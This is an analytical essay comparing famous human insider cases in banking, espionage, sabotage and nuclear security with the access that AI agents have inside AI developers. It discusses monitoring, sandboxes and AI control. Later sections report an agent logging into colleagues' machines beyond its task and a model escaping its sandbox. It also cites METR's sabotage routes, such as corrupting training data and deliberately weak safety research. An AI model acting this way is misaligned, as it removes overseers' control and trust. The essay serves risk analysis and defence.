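If Barings had discovered the losses on 31 December 1994, it would have avoided the £627 million and the later £100 million, a total of £727 million, minus the unknown cost of closing the positions Leeson held at the time.

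It is less certain that the bank would have survived. Its recorded capital was about £350 million, so the true loss would have left less than £150 million to cover the cost of closing his positions. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought the bank could have survived. The Independent published one article that presented its survival as certain and another that cited evidence that it was already technically bankrupt.

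The Singapore inspectors thought that Barings could probably have averted collapse until February 1995. At one point early that month, Leeson had recovered the losses he had made since New Year, so discovering him then would have saved about as much as discovering him five weeks earlier. Two more weeks of delay in February destroyed the bank. The value of early detection therefore depends on how large the insider's position is about to become, which nobody can tell from the losses so far.

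### The profit Société Générale did not know about

If Société Générale had discovered Kerviel's fraud on 31 December 2007, it would have found no open positions in index futures and a hidden profit of €1.5 billion. The cash balance of his main trading operation showed a surplus of €1.3 billion over the New Year. In money alone, the fraud had so far benefited the bank, but three weeks later the bank had lost €6.4 billion.

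Kerviel's results earlier in 2007 were just as poor a guide to the danger. Société Générale's inspectors stripped the fictitious trades out of the portfolio in which he recorded his DAX futures, and found these real results:

- January: a loss of €15.7 million
- February: a gain of €45.0 million
- March: a loss of €27.8 million

The portfolio made about €1.5 million over the quarter, by the end of which Kerviel was secretly betting €5.5 billion on a fall in share prices. A manager who had discovered only the true profit and loss might have thought the matter trivial.

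A trader's daily gain or loss is roughly the size of the position multiplied by the movement of the market. Kerviel controlled the size of his position but not the market. In the autumn of 2007 he held a position of €30 billion, nearly as large as the bank's equity, and prices moved in his favour. In January he held €49 billion, and prices moved against him. Every fall of 1 per cent cost about €490 million.

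Whether the bank gained or lost therefore depended on luck, as did much of the amount. The €4.9 billion loss is a poor measure of the harm Kerviel's access made possible. An estimate of that harm should be based on the €49 billion position and how far prices might plausibly have fallen before the bank could sell it.

### Which limits held

The table ranks several things that could have limited the damage in these cases, starting with the one that limited it most.

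| Limit | Worked | Existed but failed | Absent, irrelevant or too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by independent people | Kerviel and Ames, both late | Leeson | Childs, Snowden |
| The insider's own restraint | Childs; perhaps Snowden | Ames | Leeson, Kerviel |
| Money running out | Leeson, at the cost of the bank | | The other four |
| Arrest | Ames | Childs | Leeson, Kerviel, Snowden |
| Backups | Childs (spare routers) | Childs (copies of the configurations) | The other four |
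| Outsiders noticing | | Leeson, Kerviel | Childs, Ames, Snowden |

Independent checks come first because they ended two long deceptions. The accountants who exposed Kerviel and the investigators who identified Ames used records that the insider couldn't change, and both groups had to reach a conclusion. At Barings, the auditors' advice to take the back office away from Leeson was also independent, but nobody acted on it. The Singapore inspectors said that letting him run both trading and the back office broke "a fundamental principle of internal control", according to the South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse*.

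Leeson hid his losses in account 88888 for years, yet Barings' managers found the account within hours of his disappearance. This suggests that it was easy to find once somebody looked and Leeson was no longer there to explain things away, so the check Barings needed would have taken little effort.

The insider's own restraint was surprisingly important in limiting the damage. The California Court of Appeal noted that Childs could have connected to the network from anywhere with internet access, using the laptop and disc he took away from the meeting on 9 July 2008. Until the city began watching for intruders two days later, his decision not to interfere probably protected the network more than any of the city's controls did. Snowden's restraint is harder to judge, because journalists also chose what to publish and nobody outside government knows who else has the archive. Ames had meant to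 stop after one sale but did not. Employers cannot rely on restraint, because they find out only afterwards whether an insider had any.

The need for cash should have limited Leeson much earlier than it did, but Barings sent £760 million to Singapore, according to The Independent. The Bank of England had exempted Barings from its rule that banks report exposures above roughly £90 million in advance, and it supervised the main bank and its securities company as a single unit. Clarke told Parliament that in practice this weakened control over the money sent to Singapore (Hansard).

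Société Générale was rich enough to keep paying, so Kerviel never ran out of money, but his growing need for it showed in the bank's payments. In the first 18 days of January 2008, the back office had to make five cash payments of more than €500 million each to meet deposit requirements, compared with one in all of 2007. The bank had set no threshold at which such payments would raise an alert, and the staff who made them had no instructions to ask why they were needed.

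Arresting an insider limits the damage only if the insider must be free for it to continue. Ames's arrest ended his spying, but years too late to save the sources who had been executed. Police arrested Childs on 12 July, but the city waited another nine days for the passwords. German police caught Leeson at Frankfurt airport on 2 March 1995, after the bank had already collapsed.

Backups can limit the loss of a system, but they cannot restore money, lives or secrecy. San Francisco's spare routers protected it against a failed machine but not against losing its administrator, Childs, who held the only backup of the configurations. If the city had had a copy he did not control, it could have risked restarting the routers and reloaded whatever they lost. Keeping such a copy is an ordinary precaution. According to evidence at his trial, fewer than one in a thousand Cisco networks worldwide had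 needed the kind of intervention that San Francisco's did.

Outsiders rank last because none of their warnings stopped the damage. This was due more to how the banks handled the warnings than to the quality of the warnings. At Barings, for example, one outsider identified the account where Leeson was hiding his losses.

### Warnings that managers already had

On 11 January 1995, the Singapore futures exchange wrote to Barings about a $100 million shortfall in the deposits for account 88888. The Independent reported that Soo Yu Chuan, the exchange's head of audit and compliance, said Leeson's absence was not an acceptable reason for failing to explain the shortfall. Barings' Singapore office therefore had the secret account's number in writing more than six weeks before the collapse.

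Later that month the outside auditors, Coopers and Lybrand, found that £50 million was unaccounted for. On 13 February Barings' head of group risk control told its management committee that the discrepancy was an "operational error". The Singapore inspectors accused Barings' former chief executive, Peter Norris, and its most senior manager in Singapore, James Bax, of playing down the discrepancy and discouraging an independent investigation. Both men denied it, but the inspectors did not believe them. The British inquiry instead blamed failures of control and confusion among managers. In both accounts, senior people knew about a large unexplained sum while most of the eventual loss was still avoidable.

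The inspectors thought that the exchange, Simex, could have spotted signs of irregularity and was negligent in accepting Barings' assurances, according to Risk.net's *Simex Audit Division Came Close To Collaring Leeson, Says Report*. Floor traders in Leeson's Singapore office knew that much of the apparently profitable arbitrage was a fiction, The Independent reported.

Société Générale's managers had similar warnings, apart from the exchange's letters and the questions from control staff:

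- In July 2007 the manager two levels above Kerviel learned that Kerviel's main operation had borrowed €500 million twice. He only asked whether Kerviel needed to renew the loans.
- In October, Kerviel's overnight bets on three shares pushed the desk €10 million over its risk limit. Kerviel confirmed this in an e-mail exchange that had been copied to both managers above him, and neither investigated.
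- By the end of the year, brokers' commissions had reached €6.2 million, or 28 per cent of his main operation's annual earnings. None of the three managers above him examined them in depth.

Each of these facts gave a manager with authority over Kerviel a reason to look at his trades one by one, which would have exposed him. But none of them proved fraud, and a busy manager could find an innocent explanation for each.

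Much of the time in these cases passed after a warning had reached someone who could have acted on it:

| Case | Early warning | Time until the harm ended |
|---|---|---|
| Leeson | Internal audit, August 1994 | About 6 months |
| Childs | Manager learns of his sole access, May 2007 | 14 months |
| Kerviel | First alert directly linked to the fraud, June 2006 | 19 months |
| Ames | Colleague reports his sudden wealth, November 1989 | More than 4 years |

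Some warnings were clearer than others. Childs's manager knew exactly what the problem was, while the first alert about Kerviel was a routine question about seven share trades. To remove these delays, though, the organisations needed both better surveillance and someone who was required to pursue a warning until independent evidence settled it, even if the employee was profitable or hard to replace. At Barings, pursuing the exchange's letter this way before the end of January could have prevented about three-quarters of the loss.

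## How typical these cases are, and insiders who did worse

Leeson, Kerviel, Childs, Ames and Snowden are famous because someone discovered what they had done and because the harm was large, or looked as if it might be. A clerk who steals $5,000 or a spy whom nobody has noticed does not become the subject of a public inquiry. Choosing cases by their outcome causes selection bias, meaning the chosen cases differ from the rest in ways that affect the conclusion.

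The bias distorts the size of the losses, and it also means that the famous cases include too many long deceptions and failed safeguards. An insider caught in the first week rarely has time to do much harm, and when a supervisor blocks a trader's first forbidden trade, there is no scandal and nobody writes about it. But the most skilful insiders may still be undetected, so the famous cases are not necessarily the worst. Three larger collections of cases give a better idea of what is typical, although each has gaps.

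### Ordinary workplace fraud

The broadest collection is ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked fraud examiners around the world to describe the largest fraud against an employer that each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It kept only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible, which left 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

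The median loss was $104,000. A quarter of the cases cost no more than $22,000, and one in five cost at least $1 million. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, compared with about two and a half years for Leeson's and Kerviel's. Each examiner described only their largest case, so the median for all detected workplace fraud is presumably lower.

The mean loss was $1,457,000, or 14 times the median. A few very large frauds raise the mean, even though ACFE capped the top 2.5 per cent of losses at the 97.5th percentile before averaging. With that cap, the 2,402 frauds together cost more than $3.4 billion. Kerviel alone lost about $7.2 billion at the exchange rate of the time, about twice that total.

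Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme cases account for much of the total. Adding Kerviel's full loss to the 2,402 cases would hardly change the median but would triple the mean to about $4.4 million. The median therefore describes a typical fraud well but is a poor guide to expected harm, which depends on the mean. The mean, however, depends heavily on whether the sample includes a loss as large as Kerviel's.

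Losses also rose with the offender's authority:

| Offender's position | Share of cases | Median loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | about $50,000 | $890,000 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | $1,183,000 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | $4,198,000 |

Senior people can usually commit more money, and fewer colleagues can question them. But rank is only a rough guide to what someone can access, as the case of Kerviel, a junior trader, shows. An AI agent has no rank, so a developer using these figures has to consider what the agent can access.

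The ACFE survey has little data on the departments most like an AI developer's own. It included 74 cases from information technology, with a median loss of $150,000, and only 15 from research and development, with a median loss of $137,000. It also covers only occupational fraud, defined as the misuse of an employer's resources for personal enrichment, so it leaves out people like Childs and Snowden.

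### Sabotage by people who ran the systems

The best-known early collection of cases in which insiders wanted to do damage rather than make money comes from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Insider Threat Study*, Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues (2005) examined 49 incidents of sabotage between 1996 and 2002 at American organisations in sectors such as telecommunications, government and banking. They found the cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and warned that these might not represent incidents that organisations had kept quiet.

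Most of these insiders had started with access much like Childs's. When they were hired, 57 per cent received system administrator rights and another 33 per cent received other privileged access. But by the time of the sabotage, only 43 per cent still had authorised access, and most had left the organisation. Many got in with a colleague's password, an account they had secretly created, or access that the employer had forgotten to close.

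The damage was usually modest. About a fifth of the organisations suffered no financial loss, another 42 per cent lost $20,000 or less, and only 11 per cent lost more than $1 million. Childs destroyed nothing, but the $1.5 million a court ordered him to pay would put his case in this top group.

One of the costliest incidents was the kind San Francisco had reason to fear. A system administrator at a defence manufacturer had developed and run the company's network alone, and resented his shrinking role there. He moved the software that controlled production onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes. Like Childs, he had made himself the only person who could restore a vital system. After the company dismissed him for abusing his colleagues, a program he had hidden on the server deleted the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million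 and laid off about 80 people.

A later paper from the Software Engineering Institute (2008), which runs CERT, describes the wider collection as 150 insider cyber crimes and analyses 30 of the sabotage cases in detail. Work of this kind can show how sabotage develops but not how likely it is, because the researchers studied people who had already committed sabotage and did not follow the resentful administrators who never did.

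### Americans who spied

Espionage has a more complete record than fraud or sabotage. PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre, has tracked it since the 1980s. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) used public sources to analyse the 209 people then in the centre's database. Most had a conviction, but the database also includes people who defected, died before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, if there was clear evidence that they had spied or tried to.

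The database includes many failures, unlike a list of famous spies. The authorities caught 54 of the 209 people, about a quarter, before they had passed on anything. Another 38 spied for less than a year. Ames was one of 56 who spied for at least five years, so his long career was unusual but far from unique. John Walker, a Navy radio operator, spied for about 20 years, and Ana Montes reported to Cuba for 17.

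Formal permission was also a poor guide to what these people could obtain. When they began, 95 of the 209 held a Top Secret clearance and 62 had no clearance. Twenty-one of those 62 had an accomplice with access, and 10 relied on what they remembered from an earlier job. Others passed on unclassified information, which can also be a crime if done for a foreign government.

Herbig found that long spying careers had become rarer. Of those who began before 1980, 37 per cent spied for five years or more, compared with 18 per cent of those who began in 1990 or later. She called this heartening, and security may well have improved, but part of the decline comes from how the data were collected. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the database omitted anyone who began in the 1990s and was still undetected.

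### The people missing from the records

None of these collections counts the people who had similar access and never misused it, so none can supply *p*, the yearly chance that an insider offends. For espionage, a rough calculation is possible. A little over four million people held or were eligible for an American security clearance in 2015. Of the people in the PERSEREC database who began spying between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a clearance at the time. If the cleared population had been about four million throughout, the rate would be

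37 spies ÷ 26 years ÷ 4 million people ≈ 1 in 2.8 million per person per year.

The true rate must be higher, because some spies remain undetected. If the authorities had found only one in ten, the true rate would be about 1 in 280,000. Many people with clearances rarely see anything a foreign service would pay for, so the rate among those with valuable secrets could be much higher than the average. Even so, spying is very rare among people with clearances. An organisation with 1,000 cleared employees could expect to wait centuries for its first spy, even at a rate of 1 in 280,000.

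Fraud has no comparable denominator. The fraud examiners estimated that organisations lose 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud each year, and ACFE projected from this a worldwide loss of more than $5.5 trillion. The 5 per cent figure is the opinion of people whose job is to find fraud, and nobody has measured the actual share.

Many detected cases also stay out of public view. Employers referred only 54 per cent of the frauds in the survey to law enforcement, so a researcher who relied on court records would miss almost half of these frauds. Of the employers that did not refer a fraud, 35 per cent cited fear of bad publicity. Keeney and colleagues point out that organisations may also not report a case because the damage was too small to prosecute or the evidence too weak.

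Leaving small incidents out of the record makes the typical offender look more harmful than he is, and leaving out undetected ones makes offending look rarer than it is. Researchers can correct for the first gap by searching company files, but they cannot count undetected incidents.

### Four insiders with more dangerous access

Some employers entrust their staff with things more dangerous than money or computer systems. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and gave the Soviet Union information about its design. He kept spying after he returned to Britain. American codebreakers found references to him in Soviet wartime cables, and he confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

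Historians often credit Fuchs with speeding up the Soviet bomb by a year or two. The estimate is uncertain because Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, also passed secrets to the Soviet Union, and Soviet scientists still had to check the information and build an industry to use it. As with Ames and Hanssen, Fuchs's part in the harm is hard to separate from what others did.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had a much less prominent job. In the early 1970s he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Enriched uranium can be used in power stations or weapons. His work included translating confidential documents about the centrifuges. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs, and he later led the country's enrichment programme.

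Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and he admitted his role on television in 2004. He had worked for the subcontractor for less than four years, but the harm spread for almost three decades. Removing his access could not undo that harm once other people had the designs.

Andreas Lubitz used his access to crash an airliner without help from a foreign government. On 24 March 2015 he was the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. When the captain left the cockpit, Lubitz locked him out and set the aircraft to descend. It hit a mountain in the French Alps about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people aboard.

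Air traffic controllers noticed the descent and the captain tried to force the cockpit door, but none of them could stop Lubitz. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and the strengthened door kept the captain out too. Unlike at Société Générale, faster detection alone would not have helped. Stopping Lubitz would have required a second person in the cockpit or some other way to take control.

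The fourth case is less certain. In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who studied anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence against him. The Justice Department closed the investigation in 2010, stating that he had acted alone.

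A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the scientific evidence and concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax in the letters had come from. Genetic tests were consistent with a link to a flask in Ivins's charge, but the committee found this link weaker than the Justice Department had suggested. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and investigators also relied on other evidence, such as the late hours he had spent alone in the laboratory.

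Security researchers often treat Ivins as an insider all the same. Bunn and Sagan (2018), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, list a study of the anthrax letters under his name, next to studies of the Fort Hood shooter, Nidal Hasan, and of attacks by Afghan forces on their foreign allies. If the attribution is right, one scientist with ordinary access to a dangerous organism killed five people. Otherwise, the sender may not have been an insider, so an argument about insider risk should not depend on this case.

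### Lessons from heavily guarded sites

Outsiders attack ordinary companies more often than insiders do. Keeney and colleagues cite a 2004 survey of security and law enforcement executives about electronic crime. Among respondents who could tell where attacks had come from, 71 per cent reported attacks by outsiders and 29 per cent reported attacks by insiders. But in heavily guarded places, insiders commit a large share of the thefts, according to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), which is mainly about nuclear security.

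The pattern is even stronger for nuclear material. Bunn and Sagan report that an insider committed or assisted every theft whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, nobody noticed the material disappear, and they think insiders were responsible for those too. Fences and guards stop most outsiders, so the thieves who succeed are mostly people allowed inside, even if nuclear workers are as honest as anyone else. An AI developer that gets better at keeping hackers out should likewise expect insiders, whether human or AI, to make up a larger share of its remaining risk.

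Insiders have also sabotaged nuclear reactors, in one case by setting off explosives on the reactor. Bunn and Sagan think many of these saboteurs wanted to send a message to management, not to release radioactivity. The absence of a disaster may therefore show only that the saboteurs did not want one. The same caution applies to Childs's restraint. A developer whose agents have never caused serious harm needs to know whether its controls prevented it or no agent tried.

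Nuclear operators routinely tell each other about safety accidents through bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for security incidents. Each site therefore has to rely on its own experience and on the cases that became public, which are skewed toward famous scandals. AI developers could avoid some of this problem by telling each other about near misses, including attempts that a safeguard stopped.

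### Which cases to compare an AI agent with

The choice of reference class can change an estimate of harm by a factor of many thousands. Suppose that a developer expects one harmful act by an agent every ten years, and uses past insiders to judge how bad it would be:

| Case used for comparison | Harm per incident | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median workplace fraud | $104,000 | $10,400 |
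| Mean workplace fraud, with the largest losses reduced | $1,457,000 | $145,700 |
| Kerviel | $7.2 billion | $720 million |
| Lubitz | 150 deaths | 15 deaths |

The table unrealistically gives all these incidents the same frequency. Small frauds are common, but very few traders lose billions, and tens of millions of airline flights a year end without a pilot deliberately crashing the plane. An estimate should take the frequency and the harm from the same class. Combining the frequency of petty fraud with the losses of a rogue trader makes insiders look far too dangerous. The opposite mistake is to use the median loss for a class in which a few members can destroy the company.

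Ordinary fraud is a reasonable model for much of an AI developer's everyday work. Agents carry out huge numbers of routine tasks, and a mistake in most of them does little harm. DeepMind's findings about its own coding agents are consistent with this. A company can use fraud figures as a starting point when budgeting for such losses, provided it uses the mean and takes into account that agents, unlike human fraudsters, don't enrich themselves.

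The comparison with rogue traders makes more sense where an agent can commit large resources or where a hidden fault can grow, for example if the agent corrupted the next model's training data. Early detection would be valuable in those cases, as it would have been at Barings. The comparison doesn't hold for an agent that has a small spending limit and whose output is independently checked before use.

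Hazardous facilities are the right comparison for anything that could hurt people outside the company and cannot be recovered once released. Stolen weights fit this description if the model could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The developer would then partly resemble Khan's employer, which lost control of designs that other countries could use. But a weak model is not dangerous just because a company guards it well. An agent that cannot reach the weights or the safeguards is more like a payroll clerk at a nuclear plant than an operator in its control room.

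A developer can therefore sort its agents by what they can access instead of treating them as a single class. It can use fraud records to plan for the routine agents, and design the controls on the most dangerous access around cases like Khan and Lubitz, however rare those are. It has to sort the agents again whenever their permissions change. A coding agent that gains access to the model weights then belongs with the hazardous cases, even if its task is still to fix the same bugs.

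## What access AI agents have inside their developers

A developer needs an accurate list of its agents' permissions to sort them by access. Companies have said much more publicly about how much work their agents do than about what the agents are allowed to access, and the amount of work is a poor guide to access. An agent may write most of a company's code without being able to install any of it, and one that writes ten lines a day may be able to shut down a cluster.

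### How much work agents do

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures, and it measured nearly all of them itself. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company was merging in May 2026. Merging a change makes it part of the code that everyone at the company uses. Before February 2025 Claude's share was in the low single digits. In September 2026 Anthropic published further measures, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* summarises:

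| Anthropic's own figures for August 2026 | |
|---|---|
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% (under 1% in February) |
| Work that Claude leads or "collaborates" on | over 90% |
| Agents at work at any one time on the most-used internal platform | about 30,000 |
| Agent decisions that Anthropic analysed | over 1 billion |
| Decisions that an automatic monitor blocked | about 1 in 47,000 |

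"Leads" here refers to a level on a scale that Anthropic used from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to AI working with no human in the loop. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Claude leads a task when it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises, and collaborates when it does large parts of the work under close direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked entirely alone. The scale measures how much direction Claude needs rather than how much access the task requires, so a task it leads might require a few harmless files or control of thousands of chips.

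Staff estimates of how much faster Claude makes them are even weaker evidence. METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, criticised a staff survey for its sample size, question wording and framing. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, employees had put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. Researchers told METR that they made progress mainly with Claude's help, and that Claude's fully autonomous contributions were still smaller.

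METR's findings support Anthropic's claim that it uses agents heavily, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster.

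### Computing time in place of money

Leeson and Kerviel could commit their banks' money. A research agent can commit computing time, one of an AI developer's largest costs. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and decided how to score the results, and the agents designed every experiment. They used about $18,000 worth of computing over 800 hours of combined work:

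$18,000 ÷ 800 hours = $22.50 an hour

If 30,000 agents spent money at that rate around the clock, they would use about $16 million of computing a day. The real figure is probably much lower, because many agents do cheaper work such as editing code. But even a small amount of waste per agent could add up to a large cost before anyone noticed.

Wasted computing is less dangerous than a rogue trader's position. Kerviel's futures could lose many times the deposit the bank had paid, whereas an experiment costs only what it takes to run the chips. A spending limit therefore works better on an agent than it did on Kerviel, as long as it covers everything the agent starts. Anthropic's agents can hand hours of work to other agents, so a separate limit on each agent would not cap the total.

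It is unclear what limits developers set, or how much an agent can spend without a person's approval. Anthropic reported that in one week of July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing used for AI research and about 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven research. These are shares of an undisclosed total, so they do not show how much a single agent could use. Lost money is also only part of the danger, since an agent with enough computing time could run the hidden copies that METR called a rogue deployment.

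### Clusters in place of a city's network

The access most like Terry Childs's is the right to administer a cluster, a large group of connected computers that trains and runs models. Anthropic has given Claude some access like this. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the cluster. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, and it confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. If Claude had only been allowed to read error messages, it might have guessed the cause, but it could not have tested the guess.

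An agent's permissions can also come from the person who starts it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that noticed a missing resource during a test and began logging in to other machines on the cluster. It got into machines assigned to the employee it was working for, although its task gave it no good reason to look there. It also tried machines belonging to other employees but couldn't get in.

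Childs became dangerous when nobody else could administer the network. It is unclear whether any agent can change passwords or other people's permissions, or whether Claude kept its access to Anthropic's cluster after the crash. A developer could also come to depend on its agents, as San Francisco did on Childs, even if no agent seized control. One Anthropic employee said they hadn't written any code for about five months.

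### Research secrets and model weights

Most agents have to read something confidential to be useful. An agent that edits a company's code can read at least part of it, and that code may reveal how the company trains its models. Pistillo and colleagues note that official definitions of authorised access can also include a "special understanding" of an organisation, which lets an insider exploit its weaknesses. An agent that repairs security flaws needs this kind of understanding, even if it never opens a secret document.

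Training methods and model weights need different protection. A valuable training method may fit into a few lines, like the names that Ames sold. The weights of a leading model are so large that limiting how much data can leave the building, or how fast, makes them much harder to steal.

Using a model does not require access to its weights, which stay on the developer's servers while questions and answers go back and forth. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An agent that only sends questions to a model has similar access to those contractors. An agent that trains models has more, because a training program has to load and save weights. Anthropic's research agents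 did train models, but their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells, so this work is not evidence that the agents could reach its most valuable weights.

Anthropic has since put its most sensitive models on highly restricted clusters, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the clusters make it harder for hackers to steal weights and that the company plans to move more of its research into similar environments. How much the clusters protect against agents depends on which agents work inside them, much as a strengthened cockpit door was no protection against Lubitz, who was already inside the cockpit.

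Amodei also said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and that this was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. Many were presumably minor, but an agent that can find and exploit flaws like these has more access than its official permissions grant.

### Writing the code and the tests

Leeson did most of his damage by controlling what London knew about his trades. An AI agent gains some control over what its developer knows when it writes the tests or training code for a new model, or the experiment summaries that managers rely on. Anthropic included this danger in its risk assessment for Mythos Preview, with the example of a model that alters the results of safety research.

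METR's (2026) review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists eight ways sabotage could lead to serious harm. For example, a model could corrupt its successors' training data, deliberately do poor safety research, or plant hidden weaknesses in code for later models to use. It could do all three through its assigned work, without administrator access, as long as someone accepted the results.

The figure of 80 per cent covers all of Anthropic's merged code, so it is unclear how much of the training code and tests Claude writes. An automated Claude reviewer checks each change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. Those bugs were presumably honest mistakes, whereas a saboteur would try to make a flaw harder to see.

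Engineers also review Claude's code, but Anthropic warned that human review would hold up the work if Claude wrote code faster than people could read it. The company would then have to slow down or review less of the code. Claude supplies some of the evidence about its own reliability. Anthropic says Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, and another copy of Claude judged which sessions counted as successes.

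### Shlegeris on insiders and outsiders

Buck Shlegeris researches AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. He argues that security staff at AI companies tend to set up agents' access in the wrong way. He distinguishes security against outsiders from security against insiders. Facebook's users, for example, are outsiders, and Facebook must prevent anything they type into a post from revealing a stranger's private messages. It has far too many users to check each one by hand, so it relies on fixed, automatic rules that hold whatever a user does.

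Facebook's engineers need much more freedom than its users. They have to change the code, and some of them can reach machines that hold users' data. Rules strict enough to make every possible action safe would stop them from doing their jobs. The company instead asks a second engineer to review new code or approve a sensitive command. This takes people's time, but it is practical because the company has far fewer engineers than users.

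Shlegeris found that security staff often imagined agents as outsiders working through a small set of locked-down tools. He expected this approach to fail because an agent doing an engineer's job would need an engineer's wide and varied access, which fixed rules cannot secure. Agents would then need the kind of supervision that employees get, even though they could be as numerous as outsiders. He was not certain that agents would need this much access, and thought it important to find out.

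Several people who replied to him doubted it. They pointed out that a software team would also work faster if every developer had full control of the live systems and the customer database, yet most firms refuse to allow this. Large firms often deny administrators access to the logs of their own actions. An agent could likewise be limited to reading part of the code, testing changes on an isolated copy and submitting them for approval. One commenter guessed that a company could get at least 80 per cent of the benefit with no more than 20 per cent of the access. Nobody has measured this, and the answer surely varies from job to job.

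Another reply argued that agents might need less access than people. An employee who had to ask permission for every row of a database would soon quit, so firms grant broad, lasting permissions. An agent could ask a thousand times a day and receive only the rows it needed, which would be a stricter form of least privilege than employees would tolerate.

Anthropic acknowledges in its guidance to customers that constant requests for approval tire people and make them pay less attention to what they approve, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). It recommends setting a boundary in advance by limiting which files an agent can open and which internet addresses it can contact. The computer system enforces these limits, so they do not depend on the model following its instructions. But the boundary is coarse, because permission to contact a website covers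 everything the agent can do there, including things its user never intended.

The disagreement is partly about different tasks. An agent that only proposes code can work in an isolated copy, and much of Claude's 80 per cent may be work of this kind. The crashing training jobs are a better example for Shlegeris, because a narrow set of permissions would probably have left out the setting that mattered. A company could grant wide access for such an emergency and remove it afterwards, but someone would have to remember to do so. Competition also pushes companies toward wide access, because an agent that lacks a permission has to wait for a person.

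### Capability and power

The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (its ability to change the world around it). Narayanan and Kapoor question the assumption, behind many fears about AI, that greater capability automatically brings greater power, since in their view people and institutions decide how much power to grant. A model capable of administering a computing cluster may still be unable to access one until somebody gives it a login.

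This is a useful correction to estimates of harm based only on how clever a model is. Kerviel could do more damage than an equally clever trader whose bank checked his positions with the exchange. But the argument depends on people actually deciding how much access to give. San Francisco's managers never chose to give Childs sole control of the network, and OpenAI probably did not mean its agent to explore all of its owner's machines. It also requires that the system not be capable enough to get around the limits people set.

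In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. The model ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to block outside connections. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier, but this one kept trying and found a way through in about an hour. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model.

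OpenAI later restored limited access, after training the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions and adding a monitor that follows each session as a whole. The monitor covers the whole session because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since access resumed several weeks earlier. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own account and covers only a short period.

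Shlegeris's argument fits the sandbox case well. A fixed rule failed, and OpenAI turned to continuous supervision, which resembles the way firms watch their employees. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that OpenAI took the model's access away and then chose how much to return. Both points are correct. OpenAI ultimately decided what access the model had, but for a time the model had a connection nobody had granted, because it was capable enough to find one.

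### Restrictions and monitoring together

OpenAI kept using fixed restrictions. In August it announced stronger isolation for programs that models write, barriers between models and the internet, and reduced privileges, along with more monitoring, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. An agent's permissions therefore need another review when a more capable model takes over the same job.

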